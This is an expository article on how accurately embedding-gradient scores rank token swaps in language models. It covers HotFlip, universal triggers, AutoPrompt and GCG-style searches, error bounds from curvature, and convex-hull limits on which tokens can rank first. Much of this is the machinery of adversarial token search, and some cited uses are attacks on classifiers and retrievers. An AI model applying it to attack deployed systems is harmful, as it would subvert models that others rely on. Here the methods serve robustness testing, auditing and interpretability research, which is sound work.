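# How accurately embedding gradients rank token swaps, and what to do about the errors

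## Token swaps and the cost of testing them all

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A token swap replaces the token at one position of an input with another token from the model's vocabulary. Researchers who test or study language models often want to know which single swap would lower a model's loss the most. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from a chosen target. Trying every swap would give a certain answer, but with a modern vocabulary it takes hundreds of thousands of runs of the model. Since 2017, many researchers have instead computed the gradient of the loss once and used it to estimate the effect of every swap. This takes little compute, but the estimates can rank the swaps in the wrong order.

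### From text to loss

A film review classifier can output the probability that a review is negative. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, uses invented predictions of this kind as a running example. One of its reviews is "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The correct label is negative, but the model gives that label a probability of only 0.18.

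Before the classifier processes the review, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's number in the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model accepts. If each token is a whole word, this review has five. The numbers are only labels (token 4,000 is not twice token 2,000), so the mathematics represents each token as a one-hot vector instead. This vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the represented token's position and a 0 everywhere else.

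The model multiplies this vector by its embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers per token, and the product is that token's row. This row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. In large models it contains several thousand numbers. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) writes the one-hot vectors of an input as the rows of a matrix X and the embedding matrix as E, so the model receives the product XE.

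A token swap changes only one row of X. It moves the 1 in that row to a different column, so the distance between the old and new rows is always √2, as *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) notes. All swaps at a position are therefore equally large when measured in one-hot vectors, but not when measured in embeddings. For example, the embedding of "drama" may be close to that of "thriller" and far from that of a closing bracket.

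The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target label. If the target is the negative label and its probability is 0.18, the loss is 1.71. If replacing "handsome" with "tedious" raised that probability to 0.60, the loss would drop to 0.51. The true loss change of a swap is the loss after it minus the loss before it, which here would be −1.20. A negative change is an improvement when the aim is to lower the loss. Some searches aim to raise the loss instead, such as tests of whether small edits break a classifier, and they look for positive changes.

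One forward pass through the model computes the output and the loss from the tokens. A backward pass then works through the same computation in reverse to get the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes when each number in the input embeddings changes very slightly. Each position has a gradient vector of the same length as an embedding. The gradient describes the loss only very close to the current embeddings, whereas a token swap jumps from one embedding to another.

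### The cost of exact testing

The task is to find the position and new token that give the lowest true loss change. With n editable positions and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, there are n × (|V| − 1) possible swaps, and each needs its own forward pass. For 20 editable positions and 32,000 tokens, choosing one swap takes 639,980 forward passes.

Most searches make many swaps in a row. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which presents a software library for such searches, reports the time for one on a model with 12 billion parameters and a 20-token editable string. The search ran for 500 steps, with 512 exact tests per step, and took about an hour on a single graphics processor. At the same pace, testing 640,000 candidates per step would take 1,250 times as long, or about 52 days. Testing every way to replace all 20 tokens at once would take far longer still, because the number of possible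 strings is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length (*RLPrompt*, 2022). Searches make one swap at a time because 20 tokens allow roughly 10⁹⁰ strings.

Exact testing takes even more forward passes when one edit has to work on many inputs. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for universal triggers, short token sequences optimized to change a model's output on many inputs. Their objective is the average loss over a batch of examples, so testing one candidate exactly takes a forward pass for every example in the batch. With 32 examples, the 640,000 passes become about 20 million.

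The gradient shortcut replaces all of this with one forward pass, one backward pass and one matrix product. Its score for a swap is the dot product of the change in embedding and the gradient at that position. Multiplying the 20 gradient vectors by the 32,000 embeddings gives all the scores together. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for character-level text and noted that, at each stage of a search, exact testing multiplies the number of model runs by the length of the text times the size of the alphabet. In the example above, that factor is 640,000.

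The matrix product adds little computation. Wallace and colleagues found that scoring the whole vocabulary took less computation than a forward pass for every model they considered. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) note in *AutoPrompt* that the dot products take as many multiplications as a language model's output layer, which already scores every token in the vocabulary. Roughly, if each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the product for 20 positions takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, while a forward pass over those 20 tokens in a model with seven billion parameters takes about 140 billion.

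This saving is available only to someone who can compute gradients, which normally means having the model's weights. The gradient also takes a forward and a backward pass for each input in a batch. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) examined the method on document search and found that accumulating gradients over pairs of queries and passages took up most of the running time. A more efficient version cut the time per document from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware.

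### Why gradient descent does not solve the problem

A search scores token swaps because adjusting the embeddings directly may not produce real tokens. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, would move each embedding a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recompute the gradient, and repeat. This does lower the loss, but as Williams and colleagues explain, it can end at points outside the set of real token sequences. In one-hot terms, the result might be 60 percent "tedious" and 40 percent "slow", a mixture that can't be entered into a model as text.

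Each optimized vector can be replaced with the nearest token, but this can undo the whole gain from the optimization. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) describes a simple version of the replacement, which picks at each position the word whose embedding has the highest dot product with the vector. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimized an embedding and then replaced it with the nearest token by straight-line distance. The loss typically returned to its level before the optimization. They report that the nearest token was often further away than the optimized vector could move without losing its effect. Adding random noise during the optimization, or periodically moving to real tokens, did not fully solve the problem.

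That experiment used one unusual objective, but the same problem occurs with others. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites earlier work that tried to activate neurons inside a model and found that the nearest tokens could leave the neuron almost inactive. Some methods do get usable text from continuous descent. PEZ, which Williams and colleagues include in their comparison, keeps a continuous prompt but computes every gradient at the nearest real tokens. Wallace and colleagues also tried descent with a return to real tokens, and reported that gradient-scored swaps converged faster. Every candidate in a swap is already a real token, so no later rounding can spoil the result.

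### Who uses the shortcut

HotFlip began as a robustness test. Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for character changes that made a news classifier err, then trained the classifier on the altered texts to make it more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) includes gradient-guided swaps in its tests of retrievers, rerankers and reward models, all of which score texts. Wallace and colleagues used universal triggers partly to expose biases that models had learned from their training data. Shin and colleagues used the method to search for prompts. Without further training, the language model RoBERTa reached 91.4 percent accuracy on film reviews with a prompt found this way, compared with 85.2 percent with a handwritten one.

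In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) audit models by searching for inputs that lead to a specified kind of output, so that developers can find failures before release. Token swaps have also been tested on document retrieval, although *Reproducing HotFlip* reports a weaker effect on newer retrievers. In interpretability, Thompson and colleagues look for inputs that strongly activate a chosen neuron. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) do the same for 205 features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more readable parts. Ben-Tov and Sharif's list of applications for token searches in general also includes testing what a model has memorized and recovering prompts from generated images.

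### Size, sign and order

People who compare gradient scores with exact results can mean three different things by accuracy. They may ask whether the estimated change has the right size, whether it has the right sign, or whether the scores put the candidates in the right order. An estimate can do well on one count and badly on another, as these invented numbers for the film review show:

| Swap | True loss change | Estimate A | Estimate B |
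|---|---:|---:|---:|
| handsome → tedious | −1.20 | +0.20 | −0.70 |
| suspense → crime | −0.40 | +0.50 | −0.80 |
| drama → triumph | +0.30 | +0.90 | +0.20 |

Estimate B is closer to the truth for every swap and has every sign right, but it ranks "crime" first, and choosing that swap would achieve only a third of the available improvement. Estimate A ranks the best swap first, even though its sizes are far off and two of its signs are wrong.

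Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, prove the general point for any search that uses an easily computed stand-in for a demanding measurement. If the stand-in is a strictly increasing function of the true value, both have the same best candidate, however wrong the individual numbers are. They also tested whether smaller errors lead to better search results, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the size of a stand-in's errors and the quality of the resulting design was 0.23 on a robotics task and −0.24 on a task with DNA sequences. A measure of how well the stand-in preserved order correlated more strongly with design quality, at 0.64 and 0.52. The theorem also applies to gradient scores, but these figures do not carry over, because the stand-ins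 tested were trained neural networks.

*Which Surrogate Works for Empirical Performance Modelling?* (2019) reports the reverse case. It compares models that predict how well an algorithm will perform under different settings. One model's predictions were numerically close to the true values but ranked similar settings in the wrong order, so it could still mislead a search.

The sign of a gradient estimate matters when someone accepts a swap without running the model on it, because a swap with the wrong sign makes the input worse. The size matters when someone adds up the estimates for several swaps to judge them as a group. But most searches use the gradient only to shortlist the k tokens with the best scores at a position, then run the model on some or all of them. Those runs give the true size and sign for each swap tested, but a good token that the gradient ranks 5,000th is never tested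 because it doesn't reach the shortlist.

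## Scoring every token with one gradient

Whether a token reaches a shortlist depends on its gradient score. The score comes from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point by assuming that its rate of change stays the same as at that point.

### From the Taylor expansion to a score

Suppose that only one position of the input can change. With the other tokens fixed, the loss depends on a single vector, the embedding at that position. Let L(e) be the loss when that embedding is e, and let g be the gradient there. For another embedding e′, the expansion gives

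L(e′) ≈ L(e) + g · (e′ − e)

The dot product multiplies each number in the gradient by the change in the matching number of the embedding, then adds up the results. Moving L(e) to the left-hand side gives the estimated loss change, which is the gradient score:

score = g · (e′ − e)

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for a document-retrieval model. The approximation leaves out a remainder, which *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) writes as a term that depends on the distance between the two embeddings.

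A small example, with embeddings of just two numbers, x and y, shows the calculation. The loss is L(x, y) = (x − 1)² + y²/2, and the current token's embedding is (0, 0), so the current loss is 1. The gradient has two parts, 2(x − 1) and y, which at (0, 0) equal −2 and 0. Five other tokens could take the current token's place:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient score | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---:|---:|
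| A | (3, 0) | −6 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | −2 | 3 |
| C | (0.5, 1) | −1 | 4 |
| D | (2, 0.5) | −4 | 2 |
| E | (−1, 0) | +2 | 5 |

For D, the sum is −2 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 = −4. The predicted order, from best to worst for lowering the loss, is A, D, B, C, E. The y values of C and D don't affect their scores because the loss is flat in the y direction at the current point. A's score predicts a loss of 1 − 6 = −5, but this loss can never fall below zero. The true loss changes also give a different order.

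### The same score from one-hot vectors

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the HotFlip score in terms of one-hot vectors instead of embeddings. They represent a flip from character a to character b as a vector with −1 in the place for a, +1 in the place for b and 0 everywhere else. Adding it to the old one-hot vector gives the new one. The estimated loss change is the derivative of the loss along this vector:

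score = ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

Here x_b is the entry for b in the one-hot vector at that position. In a real input this entry is 0 or 1, but the derivative still exists because multiplication by the embedding matrix is defined for all real numbers.

The chain rule connects this formula to the embedding version. Let W be the embedding matrix. Raising x_b by a tiny amount ε adds ε times row b of W to the embedding, which changes the loss by ε times the dot product of g and that row. The derivative for token b is therefore g · W_b. Computing it for every token at once takes one matrix product, as Li and colleagues also show:

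G = gWᵀ

G contains one number for each token in the vocabulary. HotFlip's score is the entry for the new token minus the entry for the current one, or g · W_b − g · W_a, which equals the Taylor score, g · (W_b − W_a). In the five-candidate example, G is 0 for the current token and −6, −2, −1, −4 and 2 for A to E.

The one-hot version gives the same scores as the embedding version, so it makes the same errors. Large jumps between embeddings remain a problem even though all swaps at a position are the same size in one-hot terms.

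### The procedure

Scoring all swaps for one input takes five steps:

1. Run a forward pass on the current input and compute the loss.
2. Run a backward pass to get the gradient at each editable position.
3. Multiply the gradients by Wᵀ. For n positions, this gives a table with n rows and one column per token. From each row, subtract the entry for the token now at that position.
4. Give every forbidden token the worst possible score, which is plus infinity when the aim is to lower the loss.
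5. Sort the scores and keep the k best, either at each position or across all positions.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used this method to test translation systems. They note that its memory use grows with the number of positions times the size of the vocabulary. For 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, the table of scores takes only about 2.6 megabytes. They also found that their searches worked better when they replaced each number in the gradient with its sign, +1 or −1. The resulting scores rank tokens but no longer estimate how much the loss would change.

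The code of TextAttack, a software library for testing language models, follows nearly the same order. It computes the differences at each position. Because the goal is to raise the loss, it sets the padding token's score to minus infinity, then sorts all positions together. It goes down the sorted list, skipping any entry that contains no letter or isn't exactly one word, until it has as many candidates as the user asked for. A program that instead cuts the list to k tokens before filtering may end up with far fewer than k.

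The search must also exclude the current token. Its score is zero, so if every other token has a positive score, the current token ranks first and the best "swap" changes nothing. Other exclusions depend on the task. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words in film reviews, they tried to preserve each review's meaning by requiring the old and new words to be the same part of speech and to have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also did not replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two flips changed the classifier's answer on only 41 reviews, 2 percent of those it had classified correctly. Michel and colleagues tested a filter that allows only the current word's ten nearest neighbors as replacements. When Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on a sentiment classifier, they excluded words that express a sentiment, because a word like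 "amazing" would have made the result trivial.

Replacing a sub-word token can change how the tokenizer splits the sequence once it is converted to text, so the model may receive different tokens from the ones scored. Wallace and colleagues converted the sequence back to text after each replacement and tokenized it again. They found that this problem rarely affected their search, but their sequences had only three to six sub-word tokens.

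The product with W also requires each token to have one fixed embedding. Some older models build a word's vector from its characters or from the surrounding text, so they have no matrix of fixed word embeddings. For character-based models, the AllenNLP library's version of the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues runs a list of vocabulary words through the encoder and stores the results as a substitute matrix. Because this can take a lot of time and memory, the list is limited to 5,000 words by default, and the search can't propose any word outside it. Wallace and colleagues instead searched over characters, which do have fixed embeddings in the model they tested.

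### Lowering or raising the loss

A negative score predicts a lower loss. Published formulas choose either the largest or the smallest score, depending on the goal and on whether they use the loss or the log-probability. Ebrahimi and colleagues want a classifier to make mistakes, so they choose the largest score to raise its loss on the correct label. Wallace and colleagues choose the smallest score to lower the loss on a target label. Shin and colleagues also want the model to give a particular answer, but they use the log-probability of that answer, which is the loss with its sign reversed, so they choose the largest score.

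Sign errors are easy to make in code, since many sorting functions put the smallest number first. For this reason, TextAttack reverses the sign of every score before sorting. In the five-candidate example, sorting the wrong way would put E first, although it is the only candidate whose score predicts a higher loss.

### Averaging over a batch

Because the loss for a universal trigger is an average over a batch of examples, its gradient is an average too. For each trigger position, Wallace and colleagues choose the token whose embedding e′ minimizes

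(e′ − e) · ḡ

where e is the embedding of the trigger token now at that position and ḡ is the average gradient over the batch. They start from a trigger such as "the the the", attach it to every example, compute the average gradient, update the tokens and repeat with further batches.

Averaging the gradients over the batch adds no error. The same trigger token appears in every example, so e′ − e is the same throughout the batch, and multiplying it by the average gradient gives the same number as scoring the swap on each example and averaging the scores. The search therefore needs only one product with the embedding matrix per trigger position, however large the batch.

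However, the average can hide differences between inputs. Suppose the batch contains the example above, with gradient (−2, 0), and a second input with gradient (1, −1). The average gradient is (−0.5, −0.5), and the averaged scores are −1.5 for A, −1.25 for D, −0.75 for C, −0.5 for B and +0.5 for E. A still ranks first, but its separate scores are −6 and +3, so the estimate predicts that it would make the second input worse. C scores −1 and −0.5, and is the only candidate that should improve both. Someone who needs a trigger to work on every input has to look at the separate scores or test the swap on each input.

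Which examples are in the batch also matters, since different examples would give a different average. Shin and colleagues choose their candidates with one batch and compare them on another, so a token is less likely to be selected only because it suits a particular sample.

Wallace and colleagues also averaged gradients over two models, which used the same published word vectors, to find triggers that would work on both. If two models share a vocabulary but have different embeddings, averaging g makes no sense, because matching entries in the two gradients refer to unrelated dimensions. The one-hot scores in G can still be averaged, because each score refers to a token in the shared vocabulary.

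### Comparing swaps at different positions

The score expands to g · e′ − g · e. The term g · e involves only the current token, so it is the same for every candidate at that position. Jung and colleagues point out that ranking tokens by g · e′ alone therefore gives the same order. Shin and colleagues use this shorter formula, which is safe because they rank candidates for one trigger position at a time. In the five-candidate example, g · e is zero because the current embedding is (0, 0).

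A common mistake is to use the shorter formula to compare swaps at different positions. Each position has its own gradient and current token, so g · e differs between positions, and dropping it can change which swap ranks best. Suppose the input is P followed by Q, and the vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings P = (2, 0), Q = (0, −1) and R = (3, 1). The gradient is (−3, 0) at position 1 and (0, −2) at position 2.

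| Swap | g · e′ (new token) | g · e (current token) | Gradient score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position 1: P → Q | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Position 1: P → R | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Position 2: Q → P | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Position 2: Q → R | −2 | +2 | −4 |

The shorter formula ranks R at position 1 as the best swap, with a score of −9. But R at position 2 has the better full score, −4 compared with −3 for R at position 1. P, the token already at position 1, has a dot product of −6 with the gradient, so the swap accounts for only −3 of the −9.

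The slip causes this mistake even when the Taylor expansion is exact. Suppose the loss is 20 − 3x₁ − 2y₂, where x₁ is the first number of the embedding at position 1 and y₂ is the second number of the embedding at position 2. This loss is linear and has the gradients above, so the full scores equal the true loss changes. The swap at position 2 lowers the loss from 16 to 12, while the swap that the shorter formula ranks higher lowers it only to 13.

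With the shorter formula, the sign of the score also no longer shows whether a swap raises or lowers the loss. For example, replacing Q with P at position 2 gives g · e′ = 0, which suggests no change, but the swap would lower the loss by 2.

Ebrahimi and colleagues and Michel and colleagues both subtract the current token's term before looking for the best combination of position and token. Li and colleagues mistakenly leave it out when describing Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 search that samples swaps from gradient shortlists at all positions and keeps the one with the lowest exact loss. They define the ideal update as the minimum, over all positions and tokens, of an estimated loss change that lacks this term. A later equation in the same paper includes it. The mistake doesn't affect the search, because GCG makes a separate shortlist at each position and uses exact losses to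 compare swaps from different positions.

Another shortcut is to choose the position before looking at any candidates. AllenNLP's version of Ebrahimi and colleagues' method picks the token with the longest gradient, then uses the Taylor score to find a replacement for it. In the two-position example, the gradients have lengths 3 and 2, so this rule picks position 1 and misses the better swap at position 2. A long gradient means the loss is sensitive to small changes at that position, but a good swap also needs a real token that lies in the right direction.

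Some methods compare only positions. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to reason, estimates how much each token in an answer contributed to the score from a reward model, a model that grades reasoning steps. The method uses the Taylor formula to estimate, for every token at once, how the reward would change if a padding token replaced that token. It reverses the formula's subtraction to current embedding minus padding embedding, so a positive result means that the token raised the reward. The current token's term is needed here because the padding token is the only candidate, and without that term the formula would not contain the embedding of the token being assessed.

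Wu and colleagues then divide each step's reward among its tokens according to the size of these scores. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 53.8 percent accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.0 percent when the reward depended only on the final answer. This gain doesn't show how accurate the individual estimates are, because the training also added a reward for each step. A version that used the signs of the scores as well as their sizes did worse, and the researchers suggest this may be because positive and negative terms don't balance within a step.

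### Insertions and deletions

A swap leaves the length of the text unchanged, but HotFlip also covers inserting and deleting characters, by treating each as a series of flips. Ebrahimi and colleagues give every word the same number of slots and fill the unused ones with padding. Inserting a character moves the rest of the word one slot to the right. In one of their examples, "you" becomes "yoTu" when the third slot flips from "u" to "T" and the fourth from padding to "u". Deleting a character moves the rest of the word one slot to the left, so turning "ships" into "hips" takes five flips: "s" to "h", "h" to "i", "i" to "p", "p" to "s" and the last "s" to padding.

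The estimated loss change for the whole edit is the sum of the scores for its flips. The scores all come from the same gradient, so the estimate needs no further model runs. But it treats each flip as if the others had not happened, even though a deletion near the start of a long word changes almost every slot.

An edit with many flips can get a large total just by adding up many small terms. To make edits of different lengths comparable, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the total by √(2N), where N is the number of flips. This is the length of the edit's vector, which has one −1 and one +1 for each flip, so its squared entries sum to 2N. Suppose the aim is to raise the loss, and deleting the first letter of "ships" takes five flips that each score 0.4, for a total of 2.0, while a single flip elsewhere scores 1.0. The deletion has the higher total, but after division it scores 2.0/√10 = 0.63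 and the single flip scores 1.0/√2 = 0.71, so the single flip ranks first.

The divided score is a rate of change per unit of distance in one-hot space. It no longer estimates the total loss change, so its size isn't comparable to a true loss change. Dividing doesn't change the order of single swaps, which all have N = 1.

In the original experiments, the search chose flips about 80 percent of the time, and deletions twice as often as insertions. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) later extended the method to exchanges of two neighboring characters. The researchers tried dividing the score by the vector's length and by the sum of its absolute values, which is 2N, and found that neither made much difference. But in character-level translation, an edit can shift only the rest of one word. In a language model that reads one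 continuous sequence of tokens, an insertion shifts everything after it, so an insertion near the start of a 200-token input would count as almost 200 flips. Wallace and colleagues fix the length of a trigger before the search begins, so their search needs only swaps.

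## Why the ranking goes wrong

In the five-candidate example, the true loss changes give a very different order from the gradient scores. The loss is (x − 1)² + y²/2, which equals 1 at the current embedding, so each true change is the loss at the new embedding minus 1. The error is the true change minus the score.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient score | True loss change | Error | Predicted rank | True rank |
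|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | (3, 0) | −6 | +3 | 9 | 1 | 4= |
| D | (2, 0.5) | −4 | +0.125 | 4.125 | 2 | 3 |
| B | (1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | (0.5, 1) | −1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 4 | 2 |
| E | (−1, 0) | +2 | +3 | 1 | 5 | 4= |

The two swaps with the best scores both raise the loss. B lowers it to zero, the lowest possible value, but ranks third. A search would have to test the top three candidates to find any improvement.

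### The missing curvature

The loss initially falls by 2 per unit of x, but it reaches its lowest point at x = 1 and then rises. The score for A, which is at x = 3, is calculated as if the loss kept falling at its initial rate the whole way.

The next term of the Taylor expansion accounts for this change in slope. Let δ be the change in embedding, e′ − e, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Then

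L(e′) − L(e) ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

In the example, H has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second-order term is the squared change in x plus half the squared change in y. For D, that is 2² + 0.5²/2 = 4.125, which matches the error in the table. The term also equals the error for the other four candidates, because this loss is quadratic and has no higher-order terms.

A language model's loss has higher-order terms. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of a gradient estimate into a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, and a remainder that grows at most with the cube of the step length. They divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate to see how far the estimate can be trusted. In the example, this ratio is 1.5 for A, 1.03 for D, 0.75 for C and 0.5 for B and E. A and D, the only candidates with a ratio above 1, are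 also the only ones whose scores have the wrong sign.

### When the order is guaranteed

Computing the Hessian term for every token would take far more work than computing the scores, but a limit on the curvature is enough to bound the error. Suppose that, along the straight line from e to e′, the gradient never changes by more than M times the distance moved. The textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014) calls such a function smooth and relates M to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The bound is then

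|true loss change − score| ≤ M‖δ‖²/2

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the step. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) includes a short proof of the upper half, and the same argument gives the lower half. After a fraction t of the step, the gradient differs from g by at most Mt‖δ‖. The rate at which the loss changes along the step therefore differs from the assumed rate by at most Mt‖δ‖². Integrating this difference from t = 0 to t = 1 gives M‖δ‖²/2.

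The bound also shows when two candidates must be in the right order. Call their scores s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the lower one, and their error bounds b₁ and b₂. The true change of candidate 1 is at most s₁ + b₁, and that of candidate 2 is at least s₂ − b₂. Candidate 1 is certain to be better if the first number is below the second, which means

s₂ − s₁ > b₁ + b₂

The order of two candidates is guaranteed only if the gap between their scores exceeds the sum of their error bounds. In the example M is 2, so each candidate's bound is its squared step length: 9 for A, 4.25 for D, 1.25 for C and 1 for B and E. Only three of the ten pairs meet this condition, E with B, C and D, and E is the worse candidate in each. B and C are in the right order, but their scores differ by only 1 and their bounds add up to 2.25, so the order isn't guaranteed.

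Similarly, the sign of a score is certain to be right when the score's absolute value is larger than its error bound. By this test, only B is certain to be an improvement.

For a real language model, nobody knows M exactly, and a worst-case bound can be much larger than the actual error. Zhang and Wang estimated the constant for their cubic remainder by measuring the curvature at three points along each step. The resulting bound held in 82 percent of cases for GPT-2 and 95 percent for Gemma-2-2B, with median slack factors of 3.4 and 7.6. With bounds that loose, the condition will rarely separate neighbors in a ranking of 32,000 tokens, so it is more useful for explaining which scores are likely to be wrong.

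### Token swaps are long steps

If a step becomes twice as long in the same direction, its score doubles but its second-order error quadruples. Suppose the loss falls at a rate s per unit of distance and has constant curvature c in that direction. After a distance r, it has changed by

−sr + cr²/2

The reduction is greatest at r = s/c and falls to zero at r = 2s/c. In the direction of A and B, s and c are both 2, so the reduction is greatest at distance 1, where B is, and zero at distance 2. A is past that point, at distance 3.

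A token swap can't stop partway to stay in the range where the score is reliable. If two embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, the distance between them is √2 times that length, so replacing one with the other is a larger change than setting the embedding to zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are usually nearly at right angles to each other, although the embeddings of related words can be much closer together. Li and colleagues penalize distant tokens because long steps make the score less reliable.

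Tokens with large embeddings also tend to get extreme scores. The part of the score that depends on the new token is

g · e′ = ‖g‖ ‖e′‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the new embedding. At the same angle, an embedding that is twice as long gives a value twice as large, whether positive or negative. Such tokens collect at both ends of the ranking, and swapping to them usually takes a long step, for which the estimate is least reliable.

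*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as confusing direction with step size, because a distant token can outrank one that is better aligned with the direction of steepest descent. In the example, A and B are both exactly in that direction, and A scores three times as much as B only because it is three times as far away. D is 14 degrees off but still outranks B.

Length matters more when it varies more. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, examined the output embeddings of small language models, the vectors used to score possible next words. They found that lengths varied widely while angles to a reference vector fell in a narrow range, so length largely determined the dot products. Input embeddings may be arranged differently, but their lengths are easy to compute before a search.

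Choosing the best of many scores makes the problem worse. Even if the errors were random, a token with an overly optimistic score would be more likely to rank first out of 32,000. The top score therefore tends to overestimate how much the swap helps.

### Curvature in real models

Interpretability researchers use the same expansion to approximate activation patching, in which they replace the output of one part of a model, such as an attention head, with its value on another input, then run the rest of the model. The approximation, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of the replacement from a gradient instead. Its steps differ in length from token swaps, so its error rates don't carry over directly, but the errors arise in the same way.

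The quality of the estimate varies greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and true effects in two models that control robots. The rank correlation was 0.97 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.10 in π0.5. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained 27 percent of the variance in the true effects and were on average about twice as large as the true effects. When the researchers moved one badly overestimated connection gradually from its old value to its new one, the effect leveled off along the way.

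Zhang and Wang measured the errors for 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. Adding the second-order term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases, in one case from 7.4 to 0.6 percent. In the remaining case, the steps were so long that the correction overshot and the error rose from 22 to 47 percent. On five factual-recall tasks, where they replaced one input token with a random one, the correction removed less than a fifth of the error, so curvature at the starting point is only part of the explanation.

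These errors can move a component far down a ranking. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because it underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4.

Zhang and Wang also found that the relevant curvature comes from the rest of the network. This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. For token swaps, all the curvature comes from the layers after the embedding, because looking up an embedding is a linear operation.

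### When the order is right but the sizes are wrong

Some curved losses cause no ranking errors. Suppose the loss depends on the swapped embedding only through a single number z = u · e + c, where u and c are fixed, and always rises as z rises:

L(e) = f(u · e + c)

By the chain rule, the gradient is f′(z)u, so the score of a swap is f′(z) times u · δ. If f′(z) is positive, the score rises with u · δ. The true loss change, f(z + u · δ) − f(z), also rises with u · δ. Both therefore rank the candidates in the same order, no matter how long the steps are or how sharply f curves.

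A linear bag-of-words classifier averages the embeddings of the words in a text, ignoring their order, and takes the dot product of that average with a vector of weights to get the log-odds of a label. Suppose one gives the film review from the earlier example the same 0.18 probability of being negative, and three possible swaps raise the log-odds of the negative label by 1, 2 and 4.

| Rise in log-odds | Gradient score | True loss change |
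|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.82 | −0.73 |
| 2 | −1.64 | −1.23 |
| 4 | −3.28 | −1.63 |

The last score is twice the true change and predicts a negative loss, which is impossible. The order is still right. It also holds across positions if the score includes the current token's term, because every position affects the log-odds in the same way.

A transformer has no such guarantee, because a new embedding affects the loss through many attention heads and layers at once. The estimate can still rank candidates well if most of them affect the loss mainly through one quantity, but checking this requires exact evaluations.

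### Tokens that can never rank first

A linear score also limits which tokens can rank first, whatever the gradient is. This limit comes from the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, a rubber band stretched around the points would trace its outline.

The embedding of any token v is a weighted average of the hull's corners c₁, c₂ and so on, with weights λᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. Its dot product with the gradient is the same weighted average of the corners' dot products:

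g · e_v = Σ λᵢ (g · cᵢ)

An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so at least one corner scores as low as v or lower. Some corner therefore always has the best score. If v is strictly inside the hull, moving a short way from v against the gradient reaches another point in the hull with a lower dot product. Some corner has a dot product at least as low as that point's, and so lower than v's. A token strictly inside the hull therefore never ranks first for any nonzero gradient.

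B has the lowest true loss of the five, but no gradient could rank it alone in first place. It is exactly halfway between E and A, so its score is always the average of theirs, in this case (2 − 6)/2 = −2. Some gradients could put it in a tie for first, because it is on an edge of the hull.

The hull includes only permitted tokens. If a filter excluded A, B would become a corner, and some gradients would rank it first. An interior token can't rank first, but it can still be on a shortlist.

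Research on this effect has focused on output embeddings. A language model chooses its most probable next word by comparing the dot products of a prediction vector with the output embeddings, so the same geometry applies. Demeter and colleagues proved that some word on the hull is always at least as probable as any given interior word, and called the effect stolen probability. They used an approximate test to find interior words in small models. In one model, the test found 4,631 interior words with 50-dimensional embeddings and 2,009 with 200-dimensional ones. Among the 500 most probable interior words, the highest probability each word reached averaged 0.4 percent in the smaller version and 40 percent in the larger one.

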